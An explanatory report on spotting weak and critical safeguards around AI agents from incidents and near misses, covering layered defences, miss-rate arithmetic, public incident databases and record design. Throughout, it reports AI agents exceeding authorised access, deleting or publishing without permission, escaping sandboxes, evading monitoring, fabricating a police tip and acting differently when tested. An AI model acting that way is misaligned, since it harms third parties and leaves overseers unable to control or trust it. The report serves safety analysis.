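# Identifying weak safeguards in deployed AI systems from incident and near-miss data

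## Safeguards, incidents and near misses

Organisations that deploy AI systems use safeguards, which are technical or human measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. A filter that screens a chatbot's answers is a safeguard, and so is an employee who must approve a payment before the system can send it. All safeguards fail some of the time. Records of what went wrong, or nearly did, can show which safeguards fail often and which ones the rest of the system depends on. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have studied their accidents this way for decades, but the practice is new in AI and the records are limited.

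Much of the recent evidence concerns AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only if somebody acts on it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that when an agent misreads something, even a small error can directly alter data or set off an irreversible process.

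### The safeguards around one agent

Suppose an engineer asks a company's coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent moves towards deleting a database that other teams use.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests and stay within what the user has authorised, so that it never issues the deletion command. Some developers rely on this safeguard most. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model GPT-6 Astra, calls alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) the primary lever against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. Better training still leaves a single layer. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares the model to a doughnut whose hole shrinks with more training, but which has no other doughnuts stacked with it to cover the hole that remains.

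An input filter screens what the model reads. For an agent, this includes web pages and files as well as the user's request, because text planted there can carry instructions that divert the agent from its task. An output filter screens what the model produces before it takes effect. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has both in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans incoming material and attaches a warning to anything suspicious. A separate classifier, itself a language model, then checks each risky command before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive rationalisation cannot influence its decision. The classifier can prevent a harmful action by blocking the command, whereas the probe only detects suspicious material and relies on the agent to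 heed the warning.

Access limits restrict what an agent can reach. An agent with read-only credentials cannot delete the database, whatever command it issues, and an agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) should have no route to outside systems. Google lets its Chrome browsing agent interact only with sites relevant to the task, and uses a separate model to vet each action. Access limits prevent some harms and cap the size of others. For example, an agent confined to one project can damage only that project. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability must be configured.

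Automated monitoring tracks what the agent does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes monitors that work at different speeds. Fast classifiers screen traffic as it passes, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and offline monitors periodically review the accumulated logs. The slower monitors are needed because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. Monitoring mainly detects problems, though a monitor that can pause a session also limits harm. It also misses many incidents. The paper cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

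Human approval requires a person to authorize an action before the system executes it. Some products ask for approval at every step, while Claude Code's auto mode falls back on it after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Approval is meant to be preventive, but its effectiveness depends on how closely the person pays attention. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts concern harmless commands, but the company suspects that many users approve them by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so the habit seems to come from the stream of small prompts rather than from human review in general.

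Incident response limits the harm after all earlier safeguards have failed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks against AI agents, lists the steps: isolating the agent, revoking its credentials, preserving the logs, building a timeline, finding the root cause, and writing new tests based on the event.

### Incidents, near misses and demands

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case adapted from that log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computing task on a shared cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

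Suppose that the job belonged to a colleague and the deletion went through. That would be an incident: an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or crossed a limit that its operator had set. Suppose instead that the classifier blocked the command, or the colleague noticed in time, or the cluster happened to be offline. Then the same attempt would be a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but that a safeguard, an outsider or luck stopped. (Legal definitions of an incident are narrower, and some leave out near misses altogether.)

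A demand is one occasion on which a safeguard had to act. The attempted deletion was one demand on the classifier. If the agent had tried to delete ten jobs in ten separate commands, there would have been ten demands. What counts as a demand on a safeguard depends partly on the layers in front of it. Claude Code users can write rules that always allow certain commands, and a rule that is too broad would let dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Auto mode therefore sets aside the broadest of these rules.

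The failure rate is the share of demands on which a safeguard did not do its job. Anthropic gathered 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that its user had not authorised, and the classifier let 17% of them through. The opposite error is the false alarm, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The two errors trade off against each other. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The failure rate therefore partly reflects a choice about how much interruption users will tolerate.

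A root-cause review is an inquiry into why an event happened and why the safeguards did not stop it sooner. For the deleted job, reviewers would ask why a similar name was enough for the agent to go ahead, and why the agent held credentials that could delete other people's jobs. Such a review can change the diagnosis. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses, it found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger but had treated an earlier remark by the user as consent, so training it to recognise more kinds of destructive command would have helped very little.

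### Layers and gaps

Engineers call an arrangement of several safeguards defence in depth. *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents* traces the idea from fortresses, with their moats and outer and inner walls, to the nuclear industry. It adds that the barriers should differ in kind and that some should be organisational. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes AI developers taking the same approach, combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards so that the failure of one does less damage.

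The best-known model of how such a system fails comes from the psychologist James Reason. In a *BMJ* article on medical error, Reason (2000) contrasted blaming individuals for forgetfulness or inattention with examining the conditions they work under and the defences around them. He compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and shift. Harm gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Others are latent conditions created by design or management, such as understaffing. With a coding agent, an engineer who clicks "approve" without reading commits an active failure, while credentials far broader than the task requires are a latent condition that may persist for months.

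The case for layers rests on a simple sum. If each safeguard misses a share *m* of harmful actions, and the safeguards fail independently, then the share that gets past all of them is the product of the individual shares, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. For three safeguards that each miss 10%:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of harmful actions, then of 1,000 such actions, 100 get past the first safeguard, 10 get past the second, and 1 gets past the third. Independence means that getting past the first safeguard makes an action no more likely to get past the second. If the same 100 actions get past all three, the second and third safeguards add no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) treats whether safeguards fail on the same actions as the central question for layered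 AI safety.

Even if an attempt really has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, repeated attempts make a failure much more likely. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes that Reason's model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That emphasis suits a hospital ward better than a system under attack, where someone is looking for the holes. An agent that keeps retrying raises a similar problem without an attacker.

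### Weak and critical safeguards

A weak safeguard has a high failure rate. A critical safeguard is one whose loss would greatly raise the expected harm (the damage weighted by its likelihood), even if the safeguard rarely fails. People easily confuse the two, which leads them to repair the wrong safeguards.

Suppose an input filter misses 40% of harmful actions, and two further safeguards behind it each miss 1%. If the three fail independently, 4 harmful actions in 100,000 get through. Without the filter, 10 in 100,000 would, so the filter is weak and losing it would matter fairly little. Suppose also that a single permission rule stops an agent from deleting the only copy of a customer database, and that the rule fails once in 10,000 attempts. It lets 10 attempts in 100,000 through, but without it all 100,000 would succeed. Ranking these safeguards from highest to lowest failure rate would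 put the permission rule last, even though losing it would matter most.

An experiment of Anthropic's allows a similar comparison with measured numbers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of these, 800 were commands that the tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and neither caught 110, which gives the result of removing either one:

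| Safeguards in place | Dangerous commands let through, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Automated check and human approval | 110 |
| Automated check alone | 116 |
| Human approval alone | 910 |

The check was the critical safeguard in this setting. Human approval was weak, and almost nothing depended on it when the check was in place. The study is limited because Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers were not working on projects they cared about, and the top row assumes that they would have behaved the same way with the check running. Fatigue also mattered, as testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions on high-stakes production systems, where a careful reader may do far better than a paid tester who has already seen dozens of prompts.

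### What held, and what tests leave open

An accident that gets past every safeguard shows a series of failures, but it does not directly show which safeguard would have been enough to prevent it. A near miss can show this, because something stopped the event and the record may identify what. Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, gives this as a reason to collect near misses, since they teach how someone prevented a serious incident, whereas catalogues built from media reports mostly start from harm already done.

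Anthropic has described three near misses among its own staff. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, an engineer wanted read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the action each time. Training had failed to keep the agent from attempting these actions, and the cases don't show whether another safeguard would have caught them if the check had failed.

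Sometimes every safeguard fails and harm is avoided only by chance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replaying earlier sessions of an internal model with new safeguards in place. In one replay, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The safeguards missed it, and it did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI judged the case low in severity, but it is as much evidence of a safeguard failure as an accident would be, and a log that recorded only damage would omit it. Hospitals use near-miss reports to find latent weaknesses before anyone is hurt, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

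In tests before release, the tester knows exactly how many demands each safeguard faced, but people write tests for failures they can already imagine. OpenAI's replay followed an unforeseen failure. During limited internal use, a model built to work for long stretches posted results publicly, although its user had told it to report only on an internal channel. The sandbox should have prevented this but failed. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier. OpenAI's evaluations had not captured such behaviour, so the company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents and concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover everything. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. According to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and change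 their behaviour to suit.

The measured miss rate also depends on the choice of test cases. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of the 52 real cases. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't only reflect the difference between artificial and real cases, and 52 is a small sample. Anthropic nonetheless calls the 17% "the honest number", because agents had actually attempted those actions while working on someone's request.

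## What AI incident records exist

Anthropic could calculate a failure rate from 52 real cases because it keeps records of what its own agents attempt. Analysts outside the large developers have much less data. They can search public databases, which mostly collect news stories about harm involving AI, and read the accounts that developers have published since July 2026 about their own agents. Neither source was designed for comparing safeguards, and both leave out much of the information needed to do so.

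### The public databases

A non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, by the database's founder (McGregor, 2026), put the total at 6,173 reports in May 2026. Several reports often describe the same event, so the number of incidents is much lower. The editors counted just over 750 incidents in 2024. By mid-November 2026 the site's incident numbering had reached 1828, which suggests that the collection has more than doubled in about two years, although the numbers are labels rather than a count.

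Each incident in the AI Incident Database has a title, usually a date, and links to the underlying reports. Some are also classified under separate schemes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most prominent. One, designed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, classifies the harm, for example as financial loss or a violation of rights, and separates harm that occurred from harm that might still occur. The other, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault behind the failure. As the paper describes them, neither scheme has a field for which safeguards were present, which failed and which worked. In 2024, each scheme covered only about a quarter of the incidents, and two years later Sidhu and colleagues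 still found none that covered the whole database.

Much of the content also has little to do with safeguards. The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them by theme. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27, political manipulation for 25 and fake sexual imagery for 12. Investigators can't determine which safeguard failed if they don't know which AI tool produced a cloned voice or fake video. Only 11 of the 148 incidents concerned agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse, the group most likely to contain information about safeguards.

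Misuse cases are more informative when they name the product. McGregor points out in the talk that if a developer's hosted model serves a request it is supposed to refuse, the event is a security incident as well as misuse. In one of the new entries, Google alleges that a fraud group used Google's Gemini model to create phishing sites. If that is true, Google's safeguards let the requests through. An analyst would still have to find out whether a filter missed them or whether each request looked harmless on its own.

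The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a far larger collection. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the entries come from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then summarises each entry and tags it with details such as the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the AI system's task. The OECD also sorts entries by country and severity, but none of these categories identifies a safeguard.

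The monitor's size is misleading because many entries describe no event in which an AI system did anything wrong. Nine entries were dated 2 December 2026. Six were hazards, the OECD's term for circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm, and they included a warning from Elon Musk about human extinction and a report that Chinese companies were training models on Nvidia's desktop chips. The other three were incidents. Two were copyright disputes over training data, and the third was an AI-assisted break-in at an internet provider, in which the safeguards that failed were the provider's own.

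The monitor also files near misses as hazards. According to an entry from the previous day, a rapid response prevented automated attacks on two Greek ministries from causing any harm. Anyone studying safeguards needs events like this, but the entry's tags do not record what stopped the attacks. An analyst has to pick such cases out by hand from a category that also contains Musk's warning. The OECD itself treats the data as a measure of press attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the entries into 14 themes and tracks coverage of each over time.

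The AIAAIC Repository covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, using public reports and submissions. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which requires that the event become public and so excludes near misses that a company handled privately.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Incident Tracker reuses the AI Incident Database's reports instead of collecting its own. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models classify each incident under five schemes, which cover the severity of the harm, the risk level under the European Union's AI Act, the broad cause, and the subject at two levels of detail. Cause means the stage of the system's life at which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it. An analyst could use the tracker to separate deliberate misuse from accidents after deployment,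 but not to tell whether a filter failed or was missing.

### Strong on harm, weak on cause

On 9 November 2026 a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on the first day of a passenger trial. The AI Incident Database reproduces the city's notice, which gives the time to the minute, lists the passengers and reports that nobody was hurt. According to the notice, the bus had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle, and the cause is unknown and under investigation. An operator and a safety officer were on board, but the notice does not mention whether either tried to intervene. The public record does not show whether human supervision, one of the bus's safeguards, failed or whether the staff had no time to act.

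Records that start from press reports and public notices tend to have this gap. A victim, a police force or a court can describe harm, but the evidence about causes is usually in logs and design documents that the operator keeps. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some uncertainty is unavoidable when editors work from incomplete public reports. The failure scheme handles this uncertainty by letting classifiers mark a cause as known or only potential.

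In the editors' examples, several crashes may involve the same model of self-driving car, but the reports often contain no technical information that would distinguish one failure from another. Journalists sometimes merge separate events into a larger story and leave out the details of each. In the Netherlands, an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. The editors could not establish when its faulty parts had entered the decision process, and without that date nobody can work out which checks were in force at the time.

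*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that existing incident databases do not systematically record the information needed to identify causes. Contributions are voluntary and rely on public material, so they usually omit sensitive records such as an agent's browsing history or its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page and then sends private data to a stranger. A news report can establish that the data leaked, but only the logs can show whether an input filter missed the page, or flagged it and the agent carried on anyway. The first failure would call for a better filter, and the second for a safeguard that can block the agent.

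Even the description of harm is less reliable than it seems. When MIT asked two experts to rate ten incidents from the same reports, their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That score is conventionally called "fair". After MIT refined the instructions for the best language model, it matched the experts' level of agreement on all five classification schemes, but MIT tested the refinements on the same ten incidents. Automated classification can therefore make the databases easier to search, but it cannot supply facts missing from the reports.

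The databases are still useful for finding cases to study. In one entry from early 2026, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta although she had told it to stop. The title alone suggests that a safeguard failed, because a stop command is meant to limit harm. An analyst would have to read the linked reports, and might need to contact the people involved, to learn what finally stopped the agent and why it had permission to delete emails. There were 11 similar entries in three months, few enough for one person to read the reports and add the missing column on safeguards.

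### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers have logs that journalists lack, and they published more from them in the second half of 2026. The change followed a cybersecurity test in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers soon identified similar events that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

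In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The co-founder's broader personal tally, drawn from lab reports and other documented cases, is more than 80. The co-founder does not break down either total by company or explain what separates the 30 from the 80. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject.

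Other press reports allow a partial check. They include Mother Jones, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, and an Axios report by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Together with the TechRadar article, they describe the following cases:

| Developer | Cases described | Count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face intrusion; breach of an Australian government website; 53 images from ChatGPT users leaked online; unexpected activity on US government websites; six instances of concerning behaviour published on 16 September | 10 | Mills; Mother Jones |
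| Anthropic | Three cases of unauthorised access to real systems from misconfigured tests; a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police | 4 | Asianet Newsable; TechRadar |
| Google | Intrusion by a Gemini model into three companies | 1 | TechRadar |
| Meta | None described | 0 | |

These 15 cases are half of the co-founder's lower figure, and the total depends on what counts as a case. Some of OpenAI's six instances involved moving files onto the open internet, so they may overlap with the leaked images. Google's case becomes three if each victim counts separately. OpenAI did not consider any of its agents' activity on US government websites a breach, so a stricter definition would exclude that case. The table is also not a ranking of the companies' safeguards, because a developer that searches its logs more thoroughly and publishes more will have a longer list.

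Far more events remain unpublished. Mills reported on 26 September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had bypassed guardrails, left sandboxes or tried to avoid monitoring. Many episodes had not become public, and most had caused no known harm in the outside world.

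That number depends on how much testing developers do as well as how often models misbehave, and the total number of test runs is unclear. According to the same sources, developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and in some of them testers deliberately try to provoke misbehaviour. If something went wrong in 3% of 500,000 runs, there would be 15,000 episodes.

The unpublished episodes could still be the best existing evidence on safeguards. They include failed attempts to get past guardrails, each of which a safeguard may have stopped. If the companies sorted these attempts by the safeguard that stopped them, they could see which safeguards stop the most attempts and which rarely stop any. Outsiders cannot do this until the companies release the records.

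### Tests, internal use and customer products

Most of the disclosed events happened during training, testing or internal use rather than during use by customers. This is the main limit on what can be learned from them about deployed systems. When developers measure what a model can do, they often run it without the filters and classifiers that protect the finished product. If the model misbehaves in such a test, the event provides no evidence about whether those safeguards would have worked.

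Test conditions can also produce attempts that would be rare elsewhere. According to Anthropic's documentation, its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Mills notes that these were adversarial experiments in which the task could not be solved inside the sandbox. A customer might set such a task by accident, but the 1.5% figure is not an estimate of how often an agent will try to escape during ordinary work.

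The same events provide much more evidence about containment and monitoring, because developers were relying on those safeguards during the tests. In Anthropic's cases, containment had failed before the models did anything, because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet. The models' instructions described an offline simulation.

Monitoring was often slow. According to the TechRadar article, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the fabricated police tip, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm the Gemini intrusions. The 72 days cover only detection, while the other two delays may include time the companies spent investigating. All three delays are long enough for an agent to repeat the behaviour many times before anyone repairs the safeguard.

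In late October, agents that Trajectory Labs, an AI testing company, was running on publicly available models tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated Epoch's staff. Epoch's account, which is listed in the AI Incident Database, does not name the models or their developers because Epoch had not verified them. The account shows that Trajectory Labs' containment failed, but an analyst cannot use it to connect the event to any developer's safeguards.

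Evidence from customer products is more scattered. The AI Incident Database lists reports that Meta's AI support bot enabled takeovers of prominent Instagram accounts in May 2026. The bot was serving real users, so any safeguard that failed was a deployed one. The entry's title does not show whether the bot had too much access to accounts or checked users' identities too weakly.

Part of the difficulty is that no single party sees the whole event. According to the TechRadar article, a developer can see what its agent said and which tools it called, but only the organisation using the agent can see what those calls did to its systems. The author urges those organisations to publish their near misses. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may see nothing. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain.

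Many companies already keep relevant records, such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). McGregor had expected companies and governments to share incident data, but after eight years they have not done so in the way he hoped. One reason is that companies fear a written account of harm could be used against them in a lawsuit.

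### How the volume compares with aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send roughly 100,000 confidential reports of problems a year to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The AI Incident Database has collected 6,173 reports in nearly eight years, about as many as NASA's system receives in three weeks. The OECD monitor grew by some 2,500 entries in the eleven weeks to early December, a rate of nearly 12,000 a year, but many of those are the lawsuits and warnings described above.

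Aviation workers also describe events from their own experience, including events that ended safely, while the AI databases mostly depend on what journalists could find out afterwards. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation has a standard scheme for classifying causes, from an individual's unsafe act through supervision to the organisation's own processes. If developers released the tens of thousands of episodes that Mills describes, the volume would begin to resemble a year of aviation reports. AI is therefore held back less by a shortage of events than by companies not sharing most of their records and by the lack of a common scheme for sorting them by safeguard.

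A larger count would also be hard to interpret without information about how much the systems are used. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that, according to the AI Incident Database, reported incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. Part of any such rise comes from the effort editors put into finding incidents. Atherton says the mid-2026 batch contains a large group of incidents from Kosovo because he chose to work backwards through the local press there, and he warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency.

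Incident counts also rise as use grows. McGregor's talk gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while more of them are on the road. Total crashes could rise even as the cars improve, and the improvement would show only in crashes per mile. The AI databases don't record how much agents are used, so an increase in agent incidents might reflect weaker safeguards or more agents in use.

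## Deciding what to record

An operator can avoid many of these gaps in its own records, but it has to choose the format before anything goes wrong. Staff can rarely reconstruct afterwards which filter was running at a given time or what an agent's credentials allowed.

### Setting the near-miss threshold

Most people would agree that accidents should be recorded. Near misses are harder to define, because safeguards constantly block activity and much of it is harmless. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk must have materialised to be reported as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's open problems.

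A wide rule would record every action that a safeguard blocked, while a narrow rule would record only the events stopped by the last remaining safeguard or by luck.

Suppose an operator's agents take a million actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier performs like the one Anthropic measured. The classifier blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions, or about 4,000. Under the wide rule, the classifier alone generates about 4,100 records a month, and 98% of them are false alarms. Writing them up at twenty minutes each would take more than eight full-time employees.

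Now suppose that the agents' credentials would have stopped 60 of the 83 blocked actions anyway. The narrow rule drops those 60 and keeps the other 23. It also keeps all 17 actions that the classifier missed, of which the credentials stopped 14, two failed by luck and one caused harm. The operator now has 40 records to write, about 13 hours' work, but they give a misleading picture of the classifier:

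| | All dangerous actions | Dangerous actions in the narrow log |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 83 | 23 |
| Classifier missed | 17 | 17 |
| Apparent failure rate | 17% | 42.5% |

The narrow log makes the classifier look two and a half times as unreliable as it is, because it includes all of the classifier's failures but leaves out most of its successes. The log is accurate for the credentials because it includes all 17 demands on them, three of which resulted in failure.

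The narrow rule also requires judgement, because staff have to work out what would have happened if the block had failed. Anthropic's published near misses leave that question open. When staff can't tell, they should write the record.

Most operators would do better to apply both rules at different levels of detail. Software can record the safeguard, time, version and type of action for every block in a one-line entry. Staff write full records for events that meet the narrow rule, and check a random sample of the remaining blocks to estimate how many were dangerous. In the example, a 10% sample of all the classifier's blocks would contain about 400 entries and roughly eight dangerous actions, which is enough for a first estimate.

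Someone still has to find the serious events among thousands of entries. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that monitoring systems rank alerts and merge duplicates, provided the sorting rules can be audited and never hide a high-severity alert or a new kind of anomaly.

Operators need a separate rule for recording repeated attempts. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. An operator can keep both counts by writing one record per event and noting how many demands it included.

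### Finding the events

Automated monitors miss enough that an operator needs other sources. The best evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which uses Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, identified by the service's name or by words such as "GPT" in the incident's title, with the same number from other cloud services.

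People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. Excluding false alarms raises the AI figure only to about 39%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to immaturity, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. False alarms made up 11.0% of reports from the AI monitors, compared with 3.8% from monitors on other services.

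Microsoft's engineers resolved incidents more slowly when people reported them than when a monitor did, partly because the monitor's alert often came with a troubleshooting guide. Reports from people also went to the wrong team more often, with 14.3% needing reassignment compared with 9.3% of those from monitors.

The study's 38.3% figure is limited evidence about safeguards, because most of the incidents were ordinary reliability problems. In a closer analysis of severe cases, about half were slow or degraded service and over a third were failed deployments. Only 3.8% were malfunctioning content filters, including filters that blocked harmless requests. The data also come only from Microsoft, end before coding agents were in wide use, and exclude incidents that nobody noticed. They do show that a log of only what monitors detected would have omitted more than a third of the incidents the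 company knew about.

Reviewing logs later can reveal events that nobody was looking for at the time. Staff notice things that look wrong only in context, such as a colleague's job disappearing from a cluster. Outsiders may be the only people who can see what an agent did to their systems.

Users often catch bad output before a monitor does, as Chen and colleagues found at Microsoft. But user reports are likely to reveal a filter's false alarms more readily than its misses, because users have a reason to complain when the filter blocks a harmless request but not when it lets through a harmful answer they wanted.

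People also need an easy way to report. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops with over 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. One participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Others did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, or what to do after detecting an anomaly. These are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements, but it takes little effort to set up one address for every kind of report and name a person who must act on each one.

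Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety policies of eleven AI companies. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and four clearly described a way for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. The companies may have internal arrangements that they don't publish.

Each record should include who or what detected the event. If customers keep finding events that a monitor was supposed to catch, the monitor is probably weak.

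### Fields for each safeguard

The record should list every safeguard that could have prevented, detected or limited the event, with four facts about each:

- **Present:** whether the system had the safeguard at all.
- **Switched on:** whether it was running at the time.
- **Called on:** whether the event reached it, which makes the event a demand.
- **Effective:** whether it did its job.

The right repair depends on whether the safeguard was missing, turned off, never reached or ineffective. A missing safeguard has to be built, while one that was off may only need a settings change. If an event never reached a safeguard, an earlier one may have stopped it, or a permission rule may have let the action bypass the check. An analyst who records all four cases as "the safeguard failed" might recommend retraining a filter that somebody had turned off. The failure rate counts only cases where the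 safeguard was called on and didn't work.

The record also needs to include what stopped the event, if anything did, whether that was a safeguard, an outsider or luck. It should give the model version and the version of each safeguard, since an old failure rate may not apply after an update. It needs separate dates for the start, the detection and the report, because the gap between start and detection shows how long the weakness went unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues suggest marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, and the same labels suit the safeguard fields.

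The following record describes an event at a fictional wholesaler. An employee asked an agent to email one customer an invoice, and the agent attached a file with the details of all 8,200 customers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Near miss |
| Demands | One email |
| System version | Model 4.1; output filter 2.3; permission settings of 2 November 2026 |
| Start | 16 November 2026, 14:00 (known) |
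| Detection | 18 November 2026, 09:00 (known), by an employee checking failed deliveries |
| Report | 18 November 2026, 11:00, to the safety team |
| Finally stopped by | Luck: the customer's mail server rejected the file as too large |
| Evidence | Agent log, filter log, permission settings, rejection notice from the mail server |

| Safeguard | Present | Switched on | Called on | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
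| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: the agent went beyond the request |
| Output filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it checked the text but not the attachment |
| Limit on access to customer records | No | – | – | – |
| Human approval of outgoing email | Yes | No: a manager had turned it off in October | – | – |
| Automated monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it raised no alert |

The record shows three safeguards that failed on a demand, one that the wholesaler never had, and one, human approval, that was switched off. Human approval doesn't count as a failure in the statistics because nobody had a chance to approve or reject the email. Switching it back on may still be the quickest repair. The 43 hours before detection also matter because any other email the agent sent in that time had the same gaps in protection.

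The table doesn't show why the agent chose the wrong file. Finding out requires a separate investigation, which depends on the evidence the wholesaler has kept.

### Keeping the evidence

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They show why this evidence is needed by describing a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The flaw could have exposed confidential data to an outsider, and Copilot's safeguards did not detect the hostile material coming in or the data going out. It was unclear from public information whether the model had mistaken hostile instructions for the user's or had recognised them as hostile and complied anyway.

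Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of each component: the user's request, any web pages or files the agent read, its written reasoning, its commands and every filter's decision. Separate logs for each component matter because a log of the final answer alone can't show whether a filter ran. The written reasoning is useful, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model reached its decision.

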